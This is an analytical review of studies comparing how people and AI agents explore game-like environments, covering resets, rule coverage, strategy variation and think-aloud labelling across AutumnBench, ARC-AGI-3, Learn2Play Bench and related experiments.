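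Random sequences also have a lot in common when there are few possible actions. As sequences of equally likely actions get longer, their average LCS ratio approaches a limit called the Chvátal–Sankoff constant, which is about 0.81 for two possible actions, 0.72 for three and 0.65 for four. Short sequences have lower averages: two random windows of ten presses on the four arrow keys would score about 0.5, still well above every model's average.

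The models most likely scored low because they clicked on many different cells, which rarely match, or because they deliberately tried something new after a reset. Trying something new is a good use of a reset. A model that restores the world to test an untouched object will get a low ratio, even if that test was the most informative action it could take.

Window length gives people another small advantage, because longer random sequences match better, which slightly raises people's expected score by chance. Warrier and colleagues set each window to 6% of the run, with a minimum of 10 actions and a maximum of 50, because people's runs were so much longer than the models'. Windows exceed the minimum only in runs longer than about 167 steps. A person's display reaches that length in less than a minute, while a model that stops after 40 steps always has windows of 10.

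The window before the reset also covers the wrong part of the earlier attempt. It contains the end, but a player who repeats an opening is repeating the beginning. If someone plays 100 steps, resets and repeats the first ten exactly, the ratio compares steps 91 to 100 with the ten repeated steps, so it could be close to zero. The measure can detect this kind of experiment only if the earlier attempt was about as short as the window, which for people lasts between one and 17 seconds.

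Researchers could settle part of the question by shuffling the actions within each window many times and recalculating the ratio. If people's shuffled windows averaged 0.60, nearly all of the 0.637 would come from the mix of actions. If they averaged 0.35, people would be repeating actions in order, which is much closer to what Warrier and colleagues claim.

Some players may habitually press the same keys in the same order, and this pattern would remain after the shuffling. To check for it, researchers could calculate the ratio at random moments when the player did not reset. They should also leave out the no-ops and compare the start of each attempt with the start of the previous one.

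Readers would have to check the actions as well as the ratio, even a corrected one. In an environment without randomness, a player with a perfect memory learns nothing new from an exact repeat, which scores 1.0. Changing one move in ten lowers the score only to 0.9 but may reveal a rule.

### Other explanations for people's resets

People may need to reset more often than models because their worlds keep running while they think, whereas the models' worlds advance only when the model acts. In 25 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds, things visibly move or change even when the player does nothing. Objects can fall, drift away or pile up while a person is thinking, and a reset returns them to where they started. If this explains much of the difference, people's extra resets should be concentrated in those 25 worlds, which Warrier and colleagues could check with their existing data.

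The request for efficient exploration in the models' instructions may also have discouraged resets, since starting again can look inefficient. The prompts for the three types of test treat resets differently, too:

| Type of test | What the prompt for the exploration phase says about resets |
|---|---|
| Predicting a hidden part of the picture | Lists reset as an available action |
| Detecting a changed rule | Lists it and adds that the model can reset at any time |
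| Planning | Lists it, but warns that the model "can no longer reset the environment" |

The warning in the planning prompt refers to the later test, but the model reads it before exploring and could easily misread it as applying straight away. If the wording affects resets, models should reset most when the prompt is for detecting a changed rule and least when it is for planning. Warrier and colleagues report resets by world, combining the three types of test, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

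Memory could also explain some of the difference. A person sees each screen for a fraction of a second and may miss what changed, so repeating an opening gives them a second look. A model with a full text history can look up the earlier grids instead, and even a partial record reduces the need to repeat an opening just to see it again.

A record can't replace every reset, though. To find out what happens if the second move is up instead of right, the player has to get back to the position after the first move, however well they remember the original attempt. Better memory can explain why models repeat themselves less, but not why Claude almost never went back to the start.

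Warrier and colleagues describe the association between people's resets and better scores as consistent with hypothesis testing, but they don't claim to have shown that resets cause the better scores. They leave that question to experiments in which researchers control who can reset. Comparing the roughly 20 people who attempted each problem wouldn't answer it, because people who try harder probably both reset more and score higher, so resets could predict success without contributing to it.

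A proper experiment would randomly assign players to explore one of three versions of a world. In the first, players could reset whenever they liked. In the second, they couldn't reset at all. In the third, the world would reset at the same moments that a player in the first group had chosen. If people use resets as experiments, the first group should do best on the later test, because its members can choose when to start again and know what they want to compare. If resets help only because players see the beginning several times, the third group should do about as well as the first.

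Models would also need to be tested on a version whose prompt explains that a reset lets them repeat an opening and change one move. If they then reset more but score no better, too few resets wasn't what limited their scores. This test would be affordable for at least one model, since detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% takes about 290 runs in each version, or a little over two runs of each of the 129 problems.

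### Reset rules and costs in ARC-AGI-3

In AutumnBench, resets don't lower the score because exploration isn't scored, and each reset restores the whole world. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter about both how exploration affects the score and what a reset restores.

According to ARC Prize's documentation, a reset restarts only the current level if the player has taken an action since the level began. Otherwise it restarts the whole game, so an agent that resets twice in a row goes back to level 1. Competition mode prevents this by turning full resets into level resets. In that mode, an agent can't return to an earlier level to check a rule it learned there, and has to retest the rule in its current level.

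ARC Prize's scoring rules don't mention resets by name, but a reset changes the game's state, so it counts as an action. Repeating the opening after a reset takes more actions.

In the small game, a player who finds the gap by accident and heads straight for the yellow cell finishes in 8 actions. A player who runs both experiments first needs 16. The first three attempts take 2, 3 and 5 actions, including the resets, and finishing takes 6 more. With a human baseline of 12 actions, the first player scores the maximum of 115% for the level and the second scores (12/16)², or 56%.

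These experiments greatly lower the player's score for the level but have little effect on the score for the whole game. The first level of a six-level game has only 1/21 of the weight, so the player loses less than three percentage points of the game score. The experiments are worth that loss if the next level has two red cells and the player already knows what to look for. An agent that plays for the score should therefore experiment early. Some games also offer an undo, which takes fewer actions than a reset when the player wants to change only the last move.

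*ARC-AGI-3* reports that some test-centre players reset levels after finding a solution, which raises the question of whether the human baseline should count all their actions or only those in the last attempt. For example, a player who explores for 40 actions, works out the solution, resets and finishes in 8 would have used 49 actions by the first count, including the reset, and 8 by the second.

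An agent that finishes in 20 actions would score 16% against a baseline of 8 and the maximum of 115% against a baseline of 49. The paper defines efficiency as the total number of actions on first exposure, which suggests the baseline is 49. If so, resetting could only have increased these players' totals, so they either misunderstood the count or wanted a neat solution. ARC Prize could clear this up by stating how it treats resets when it calculates the baseline.

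Some resets in ARC-AGI-3 are forced, because ARC Prize's software accepts no other action after a player loses a game. A player who keeps losing will therefore reset often, so a high reset count doesn't necessarily mean that the player is experimenting a lot. ARC Prize's sample agent, which plays at random, resets only to start a game or after losing one.

In some agents, the model doesn't decide when to reset either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent in which a language model chooses the ordinary moves and a separate control program restarts the level when necessary. Counting this agent's recorded resets would mostly measure how often the control program had to intervene.

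The same agent can do part of what a reset does without using any actions in the real game. In one version, the model writes a program that imitates the game, runs its past actions through it, and checks whether the predicted screens match the recorded ones. If they don't, the model has misunderstood a rule. Rodionov points out that a match doesn't prove the program is right about situations the agent hasn't seen, so the agent still has to test new moves in the real game.

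ARC-AGI-3 would be a good place to study people's resets, because the games don't add no-ops while a player thinks. ARC Prize's analysis of the 342 public replays covers solve rates, the levels where people get stuck and the number of actions they use, but not resets. Researchers could sort the resets in these replays by what came before and after. A reset that follows a lost game was forced. One that leads directly to a short, complete solution was probably an attempt to finish in fewer actions. The resets most likely to be experiments are those where the player then repeats the previous opening moves before trying a different one.

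Before the games began, Liu and colleagues taught every participant how to reset the current level. Their think-aloud recordings can often show why a player reset. For example, a player who resets and says "let me try that again without touching the red one" almost certainly did so to try a different approach, while one who says "I've messed this up" was probably just starting over.

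## Do people explore more widely than agents?

Exploring widely can mean seeing more of an environment's rules in action, or trying a wider range of plans before settling on one. In AutumnBench, people saw more of the rules than the AI models did. In a newer set of text games, the most successful students varied their plans more than some agents, but the average student scored far below nearly every agent.

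### Rule coverage in AutumnBench

An AutumnBench world is a short program containing conditional rules, such as revealing a hidden treasure when it is clicked. Rule coverage is the share of these rules that take effect at least once while the player explores. It measures breadth of exploration better than the number of different cells clicked, because a player may click fifty empty cells without triggering any rule.

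Warrier and colleagues calculated average coverage and its correlation with scores on the later tests:

| Player | Rules triggered | Test score | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 90.2% | 0.02 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.5% | 25.6% | 0.40 |
| o3 | 78.4% | 27.5% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 19.4% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 19.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 | 69.3% | 15.7% | 0.34 |

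Claude came closest to people even though it almost never reset, so a player can trigger most rules without going back to the start.

People's runs were about ten times as long as the models', and a longer run triggers more rules even if the player has no plan. In the problems where one rule changes, Warrier and colleagues' random player set off the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, and every time in 24 of the 43 worlds. Comparing coverage after the same number of chosen actions would be fairer. A rule can also take effect without the player noticing, for instance when two drifting objects collide while the player is looking elsewhere.

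The correlations appear to compare the 43 worlds with one another, judging from the reported significance levels. Differences in coverage account for 8% to 16% of the variation in the models' scores. Even that may overstate the benefit of seeing more rules, because simple worlds are probably easier both to cover and to pass. People's coverage was so high in nearly every world that it couldn't predict much.

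Exploring for longer doesn't seem to help the models much either. After allowing for the difficulty of each world, Warrier and colleagues found no relationship between the length of o3's runs and its scores, and only a weak one for Qwen3.

The gap in coverage also looks too small to explain the gap in scores. Suppose each problem depended on three rules picked at random, and anyone who had triggered all three would solve it. Claude would then score about 56% and people about 79%, but Claude scored 25.6%. Unless it happened to miss exactly the rules the tests depend on, most of its failures must have come from what it did with the rules it had seen.

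### An agent that already knows the rules

Warrier and colleagues also built an agent with direct access to each world's program, so it had nothing to discover. To fill in a hidden part of the picture, it ran the recorded actions through the program and chose the option that matched. To find a changed rule, it ran the original and altered worlds side by side and reported the first step where they differed. To reach a goal, it searched sequences of moves. It still scored below people on all three types of test.

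This is good evidence that exploration can't explain the whole gap, since the agent knew the rules perfectly and still scored below human level. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gap remains once a player knows the rules, because the result depends on how well the agent used its knowledge. It searched at most ten moves ahead, so it couldn't find longer solutions. In worlds with randomness, two runs can differ by chance even when no rule has changed. The human score also came from selected attempts.

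In DiG-bench, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly every game once it knew the rules and goal, so finding them was most of the difficulty. The two results are compatible, because a game can be hard to figure out, hard to play once understood, or both.

Some of the models' failures on AutumnBench clearly came after exploration. Warrier and colleagues found that models often identified a contradiction between the test and a rule they had learned, but still used the rule in their answers. More exploration might have kept the models from learning the wrong rule, but they already had enough evidence to drop it.

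*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* describes a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather. A model's score can therefore rise a lot without much change in how it explores.

### How Learn2Play Bench works

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared students with much newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. The player sees a description of the situation, a list of available actions and the result of each action taken, then gets a score at the end of the attempt.

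Players attempt each game five times, except the five hardest, which they attempt ten times. Ten of the games are identical on every attempt. In the other ten, details such as the characters or the menu change but the rules stay the same, so a player who has memorised a list of moves will get stuck.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues paid them, with a bonus for the highest scores, and did not let them use AI tools or code. Each agent played every game three times, with no memory of its other attempts. Many agents ran in coding harnesses, where they could write programs to test their ideas.

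Scores are percentages of a reference score. The reference is the best possible score in 14 of the games and a less certain figure in the other six. The five hardest games make up half of the overall average.

### Which students beat the agents?

Li and colleagues report that top-performing people reach higher peak scores than any agent they tested. This is true of the single best student in each game, but not of the top three:

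| Players | Average best score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

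Claude Code is Anthropic's coding harness, and OpenCode is an open-source one. The average for all students appears only in the paper's appendix. Of the 31 combinations of model and harness or memory method that Li and colleagues tested, 30 beat that average, including some that remembered nothing between attempts. Some students may have stopped after an attempt or two, giving them fewer chances at a high score, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points between the average student and the best agent.

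The headline comparison also calculates human and agent scores differently. In each game, the human score is the highest among at least 21 students, while the agent's score is the average of its best scores from three trials. For scores of 40, 60 and 80, the human method would give 80 and the agent method would give 60.

Li and colleagues publish enough about the spread between trials to estimate how much the same selection would raise the agent's score. The largest of three numbers is always at least 0.58 standard deviations above their average, so choosing Claude Code's best trial in each game would raise its score from 81.8 to at least 84.5, and probably to around 90. Claude Code would then beat the best students, even though each of its best trials would be chosen from only three.

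The best-student figure, like AutumnBench's aggregate player, combines different people's successes. It shows that someone in a group of students can usually find an excellent strategy, but it is poor evidence that people in general learn these games better than current agents do. The average over all students suggests the opposite.

### Do people vary their plans more?

Li and colleagues also compared how players behaved in the ten games that never change. They measured the similarity between the actions in one attempt and those in the next:

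> similarity = 2 × number of matching actions / total actions in both attempts

Actions count as matching only if they appear in the same order in both attempts. The average score was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. For two attempts of 20 actions each, these scores correspond to about 11 matching actions for people and 13 for agents.

After their score fell, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people change strategy and recover from failures more often, while agents stick with a reliable strategy that may not be the best one.

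The people in this comparison are the top three students in each game, whom Li and colleagues chose for their high peak scores. Anyone who reaches a high peak is likely to have set a new personal best along the way, so the selection favours people on the second measure. With only 39 setbacks, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if both groups recovered equally often. Some of the setbacks also come from the same player, which further weakens the evidence.

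The agents aren't the strongest ones, either. They all use Claude Opus 5 with one of six memory methods, and they scored between 50.7 and 66.1 on the full benchmark, well below the same model's 81.8 in Claude Code. One method discards everything after each attempt. Another saves sequences of moves from successful attempts and adds them to the model's instructions, which probably encourages repetition. Because the comparison is between the most successful students and middling agents, the difference might be due to skill rather than to whether the player is a person or an agent. Reporting the same figures for all students and for Claude Code would help to separate the two explanations.

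The bonus gave people another reason to vary their play. A student hoping for the highest score loses little by risking a new plan, whereas a player trying to do well on every attempt should repeat a plan that works. The scores fit this explanation, since the best students' top scores were higher than Claude Code's, but their average over all attempts was much lower.

Li and colleagues point out that their similarity measure doesn't show whether an action was good exploration. In AutumnBench the comparison came out the other way round. People's actions before and after a reset were more alike than the models', and Warrier and colleagues interpreted the repetition as careful experimentation. Both interpretations could be right, because repeating an opening with one change is a good test but repeating a mediocre plan for the fifth time isn't.

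### Stopping too early

The game records contain clearer examples of agents that stopped exploring too soon. In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make valuable gems, and the best possible score is 791. After one combination failed, an agent using Opus 5 wrote itself the rule "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. In another trial, an agent tried one combination of jade and opal, which produced only slag. It later told itself to avoid a class of combinations that it had never tested.

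People sometimes stop exploring too. In Model Auditor, players probe a machine to work out how it behaves and then predict its outputs. One of the two best students used 40 probes on the first attempt, 17 on each of the next two, then 1, then none. The other used 17, then 40, then none. By contrast, on its fourth attempt an Opus 5 agent began writing programs to search for the machine's rule, and on its fifth it checked that no other rule fitted the data. It got full marks on both attempts. The students may have become tired or overconfident, but they also had no way to run code.

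In Haunted Inn, where players assign guests to rooms, the problem was planning. An agent knew which guests couldn't stay next to each other but filled the rooms greedily, leaving nowhere safe for the last guest. On its next attempt, it kept some rooms free. More exploration wouldn't have taught it anything new about the rules.

The games that change between attempts test whether a player has learned a rule or only a successful sequence of moves. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes. In three of its attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the menu kept changing and the king sometimes refused the dish. To measure this kind of failure, Li and colleagues also had agents play versions of these games that stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed.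 The difference was smaller for Opus 5, which improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison for people, so it isn't clear whether students would also learn more slowly when the details change.

### Children and early learning agents

The idea that people explore better than agents predates language models. In their 2020 maze study, Kosoy and colleagues wanted to compare children directly with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They put children in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world already used to train such agents, and built a controller that gave the children the same four movements as an agent.

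Kosoy and colleagues compared the children's routes with depth-first search, a simple procedure that follows an unexplored path to its end and then returns to the last path it passed by. The children's choices matched this procedure 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when they were looking for a sweet. The researchers suggest that free exploration gave the children a mental map that they used to search more efficiently.

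Kosoy and colleagues expected most reinforcement-learning agents to search less systematically, because the usual methods reward an agent for returning to interesting places only after it has found them by chance. This was a reasonable prediction in 2020, but the paper didn't test it, as it contains no results from a reinforcement-learning agent.

In a second experiment, with children aged four to six, some children found a trail of small rewards leading to the goal and explored less of the maze as a result. Kosoy and colleagues had expected these children to struggle later, when the direct route was blocked, but the early data showed no disadvantage.

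A follow-up, *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), moved from mazes to a task in which children work out which objects are "blickets", meaning that they have a causal effect. The paper describes a problem with training an agent to explore like a child. Rewarding the agent for identifying blickets correctly would teach it the optimal procedure, which children don't necessarily follow.

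### Adults and language models as experimenters

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 306 adults and six language models. A machine lights up when the right objects are on it. The player can test any combination of four objects as often as they like. They then have to say which objects, called nexioms, control the machine, and whether it needs all of them or any one of them.

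Each object either is or isn't a nexiom and there are two possible rules, so the player starts with 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations. Samiei and colleagues measure how much a test achieves by its information gain:

> information gain = log₂(explanations before the test / explanations after it)

A test that halves the possibilities provides one bit of information. After a first test with a single object, about ten explanations remain if the machine lights up and more than 20 if it stays dark. When the machine needs two nexioms at once, no single object lights it, so the player either gets many uninformative results or switches to testing combinations.

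Adults were correct about both the objects and the rule in 48 of 51 cases when any nexiom would do, but in only 34 of 51 when the machine needed all of them:

| Player | Any nexiom works | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
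| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on the harder rule. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. As in Learn2Play Bench, the result of the comparison depends on which people are used as the human baseline.

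GPT-5's lead is less certain than it appears from the percentages. Each model had 24 trials per rule, but these covered only six arrangements of the nexioms, each repeated four times with settings that make a model's replies nearly identical. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with humans being generally better at this kind of exploration.

People can stop testing too early. Under the harder rule, adults averaged 9.6 tests and those who found the full answer averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed must have averaged only about six. Some of them may have cared less about the answer, so more tests wouldn't necessarily have helped them find it. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful trials, close to the successful adults' average.

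Two further groups of adults saw the results of tests they hadn't chosen, and they learned less than the people who had chosen them. One group watched a replay of another person's tests and results. Under the harder rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen those tests. The other group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. Proposing one test and seeing the outcome of another was probably confusing, which may be why this group did worse than the people who only watched.

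This is relevant to rule coverage in AutumnBench, which doesn't measure what the player was trying to find out. The people who watched saw the same evidence as the people who acted, so both groups would get the same score on any measure of what they had seen. But a test result is more useful to someone who had a reason for running the test.

### Comparing agents with a simple search program

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with search programs a few lines long instead of with people. Its three tasks were designed to tempt players to stop looking after an early, mediocre success. In each task, the player has a fixed number of queries, and only the best result counts.

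In the first task, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. The search program spreads the first 80% of its queries across the whole range and places the rest close to the best point found so far. In the second task, the player explores a branching tree where some branches start well but barely improve, while others start badly and end with the highest rewards.

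In the third task, the player sets 15 switches and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions are satisfied. Setting four of the switches to one particular combination satisfies 80 conditions. Getting only some of those four right satisfies none of the 80, so small adjustments give no hint of the right combination. A random guess has a one-in-sixteen chance of finding it, and 24 random guesses have about a 79% chance. With 48 queries, the search program makes 24 random guesses and then improves the best one.

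In a single run, no model matched the search program on any of the three tasks. Splitting the same number of queries into several short runs, each starting afresh, often brought models closer. The table gives average results with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible:

| Task | Search program | GPT-5, one run of 48 | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 | Qwen2.5-7B, one run of 48 | Qwen2.5-7B, best of four runs of 12 |
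|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Branching tree | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Switches | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Splitting one run of 48 queries into four shorter runs improved results. This can't help a player who already searches well, because the single run could include every query from the four short ones. It helps a model that keeps searching near its first decent result, because each new run makes it start somewhere else. On the hidden curve, for example, Qwen2.5-7B made most of its queries near a low hill it had already found.

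Six periodic summaries also raised Qwen2.5-7B's result on the hidden curve from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries listed every point tried so far and identified the gaps between them, so they prompted the model to explore as well as shortening its history.

JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so these figures probably understate its ability. But more reasoning doesn't reliably improve performance, since GPT-5 Mini did worse on the hidden curve and the tree with medium reasoning than with minimal.

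A search program is in some ways a better reference than a group of people. Its performance doesn't depend on boredom, bonuses or who signed up, and it proves that a better result was possible with the same number of queries. But JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote both the traps and the programs, so the programs suit these tasks unusually well. Nobody can write such a program for a game with unknown rules without first working out what there is to search.

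The programs also can't show whether people would fall into the same traps. Many probably would, given how early some adults stopped testing the nexiom machine. If people and models both settled for the low hill, they would share a weakness in searching. If only the models did, the way people avoided the trap might suggest how to fix the models' searching.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tested people and models on a task where they repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs. Players can explore such a task at random, or they can use directed exploration, which means deliberately choosing the options they know least about. When the payoffs stayed the same, models that reasoned before answering could behave much like people. When the payoffs kept changing, even these models explored more randomly than people did. They tried plenty of different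 options but showed almost no directed exploration.

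## What are people and agents trying to find out when they act?

A replay of a player pushing a block against a wall six times looks the same whether the player was testing an idea, following a plan or making a mistake, so researchers need other evidence of what the player was thinking.

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied a similar problem in Tetris, where players turn and shift falling pieces to fit them together. They distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which make a problem easier to solve. Rotating a piece to see whether it fits, instead of picturing the rotation, is epistemic. If the player then turns the piece back, the log can appear to show a corrected mistake. But Maglio and Kirsh reported in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that people undid a larger share of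 their moves as they improved. Researchers dispute whether this holds across a wider range of players, but an undone move is still weak evidence of an error.

Loader (2012) points out in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy* that the two kinds of action also overlap. Any scheme for labelling actions therefore needs a category for actions that are both.

### How the think-aloud study labels actions

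In their October 2026 think-aloud study, Liu and colleagues used players' speech to label the 144 completed ARC-AGI-3 games. They also collected 250 published agent trajectories on the same 25 public games, 100 from models in a direct setup and 150 from models with harnesses. Their main comparisons use 119 successful runs with VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. OPINE-World is a harness that has a model propose rules and check them against past play.

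They began by listing the games' mechanisms, meaning rules with a condition and an effect. In BP35, for example, clicking a green support removes it. Two of the researchers catalogued 354 mechanisms, of which they describe 320 as required to finish a game and 34 as optional. They then labelled four things in each trajectory, with much of the work done by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Label | Source of the label | Labels checked by hand | Correct |
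|---|---|---|---|
| When a mechanism first takes effect | Detection code that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for each game | 30 | 30 |
| When the player first recognises it | GPT-5.6 Sol, from words and actions | 100 | 97 |
| The purpose of a stretch of play | GPT-5.6 Sol, from words and actions | 30 | 30 |
| Errors and corrections | The game's code, the player's words and what happened | No figure given | |

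These checks are encouraging but small. If one purpose label in ten were wrong, a check of 30 would still find no errors about 4% of the time. Only one author did the checking. By comparison, in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two people coded 162 remarks and measured their agreement before dividing up the rest. Liu and colleagues also say they reviewed the purpose categories more generally, but not how many labels they changed.

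Language models have been less reliable in a related task. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn people's speech during an arithmetic puzzle into diagrams of the steps they considered. Each of the seven models agreed with two human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. Those models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, and drawing a diagram is harder than choosing a category.

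The wording of the labelling instructions is a bigger worry. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and had another model judge how the models still reached the right answer. Across four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of cases labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The distinction between exploring and testing a hypothesis could be just as sensitive to wording, since "I'll click this and see if it opens" might count as either. Repeating the labelling with differently worded instructions would show how much the results depend on the wording.

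### One player's experiments in SC25

In the game SC25, a participant guessed that a yellow pattern triggers teleportation. The participant drew the pattern, checked where the character ended up and found that the guess was right.

Later, a teleport took the character somewhere unexpected. The participant went back over the earlier actions, tried other patterns, and then suggested that size might matter and that the character had to be larger to return.

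Liu and colleagues label the first episode as testing a hypothesis and the second as investigating an unexpected outcome. The participant draws patterns and looks at what happens in both, so the episodes would be hard to tell apart without the commentary.

They contrast these with exploring an unfamiliar situation without a hypothesis. In LF52, a participant said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, clicked on them and tried jumping a green object across them. The participant proposed an explanation only afterwards.

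### How much play is aimed at learning?

At first sight, the successful agents spent more of their actions on pursuing goals than people did:

| Purpose | People | Successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal or subgoal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| Not in these categories | 15.3% | 0.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the last row, which is the remainder after adding up the published figures. Liu and colleagues don't explain it, but people sometimes play without saying anything useful. Excluding that row, 56% of people's actions and 57% of agents' were purely for a goal, and the rest were at least partly to gain information.

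These adjusted figures assume that the unlabelled actions resembled the labelled ones. They may not have, since people might stop talking when they are confidently carrying out a plan or are stuck. Even so, the results give little reason to think that people devote a larger share of their play to learning.

People used about 950 actions per game, compared with about 400 across all 250 agent runs, some of which ended before the game was finished. A similar share of actions spent on learning can therefore represent many more actions for people than for agents.

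### Exploring with and without a hypothesis

The clearest difference is in how people and agents gathered information. These percentages cover all actions with an information purpose, including those that also pursued a goal:

| Type of information-seeking | People | Successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected outcome | 9.8% | 4.8% |
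| A combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Too little evidence to say | 0.3% | 0% |

The combined category makes it uncertain whether people explore without a hypothesis more often than agents do, even though the table's figure for people is four times as high. If all of the agents' actions in the combined category included some exploration without a hypothesis, the agents' total for such exploration would be 46.2%, higher than people's. If all of those actions included hypothesis testing, the agents' total for hypothesis testing would be 84.5%. The true figures could be anywhere between those in the table and these totals.

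The gap in the combined category may come from how people and agents state their aims. An agent can write a plan with several aims and then make several moves, while a person's running commentary is easier to split into short stretches with one aim each. Labelling every action separately, or allowing several labels per stretch in both groups, would make the comparison fairer.

When agents didn't know a level's goal, they named at least one possible goal in 79 of 83 cases, while people did so in 36 of 57. Agents may think of more possibilities, or they may just be quicker to put a guess into words. A person can click on a strange object and say only "what's this?", while a model that writes out its reasoning will often add a guess about the answer.

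People can explore carefully without a hypothesis. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) taught 20 students to program a toy robot tank, then asked them to think aloud as they tried to find out what its repeat key did. The key takes a number, N, and makes the robot repeat the previous N instructions once. At first, 17 students assumed that N was the number of repetitions.

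Nineteen of the 20 students found the answer within 45 minutes. Seven, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Theorists, worked out the number's role by thinking of a new explanation that fitted what they had seen. The other 13, the Experimenters, gave up on their early ideas and varied their programs until a result suggested the answer. Before finding it, they ran an average of about six experiments without stating a hypothesis. Across all students, 28% of experiments had no stated hypothesis.

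So the Experimenters were sensible to explore without a hypothesis once they had run out of good hypotheses. The ARC-AGI-3 players may have done the same, or they may have explored this way mostly when something new appeared, as in LF52. Liu and colleagues don't report when in a game this exploration happened, but it should be possible to find out from their data.

### How soon do players recognise a rule?

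Liu and colleagues also measured how many actions pass between a rule first taking effect and the player recognising it:

> recognition delay = action at first recognition − action at first trigger

The average delay was 90.8 actions for people and 24.4 for agents with harnesses. The delay can be negative because players sometimes work out a rule in advance. One person playing TU93 identified the green endpoint as the goal before action 14 and reached it after action 23. People anticipated 4.0% of the rules in the human comparison, and agents anticipated between 5.6% and 11.3%, depending on the harness setup.

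People's longer games explain part of the gap. But people's average delay is 3.7 times as long as the agents', while their games used only about 2.4 times as many actions as the average agent run. So people probably also needed more actions to understand a rule, or at least to show that they had.

The delay includes both the time taken to understand a rule and the time taken to show that understanding. Liu and colleagues accept as evidence either a correct statement or purposeful behaviour that rules out other explanations. A person who understands a rule but says nothing, and has no immediate use for it, will seem to recognise it late. An agent that writes notes after each move has more chances to record the same insight.

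Written records can be an incomplete guide to what an agent understood. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra finished 12 of the 25 games, and its records show that it recognised 77.5% of the main rules in the levels it reached. With the Provider Adapter harness, it finished all 25, but its records show that it recognised only 41.2% of the rules. It almost certainly didn't understand less when it finished more games, so more of its understanding must have been missing from the public record.

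The average delay includes only rules with both a trigger and a recognition. People have both in 1,425 of 1,825 possible cases, or 78.1%. If the missing rules are mostly ones that players never understood, the averages make learning look faster than it was.

The trigger records may also have gaps. People triggered 98.4% of the main rules in the levels they reached. With Claude Opus 5, VISTA finished every game but triggered only 294 of the 320 rules that Liu and colleagues describe as required. Either some of those rules weren't required or the detection code missed some triggers. The check of 30 triggers couldn't reveal missed ones, because it covered only triggers that the code had recorded.

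### Rough and exact descriptions

People more often described rules roughly, leaving out details such as timing or distance. Liu and colleagues call this a qualitative representation. One participant playing the game TU93 said that an enemy follows the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves behind the enemy stays. In the same game, an agent using OPINE-World described a patrolling enemy by five row coordinates and a round trip of eight moves.

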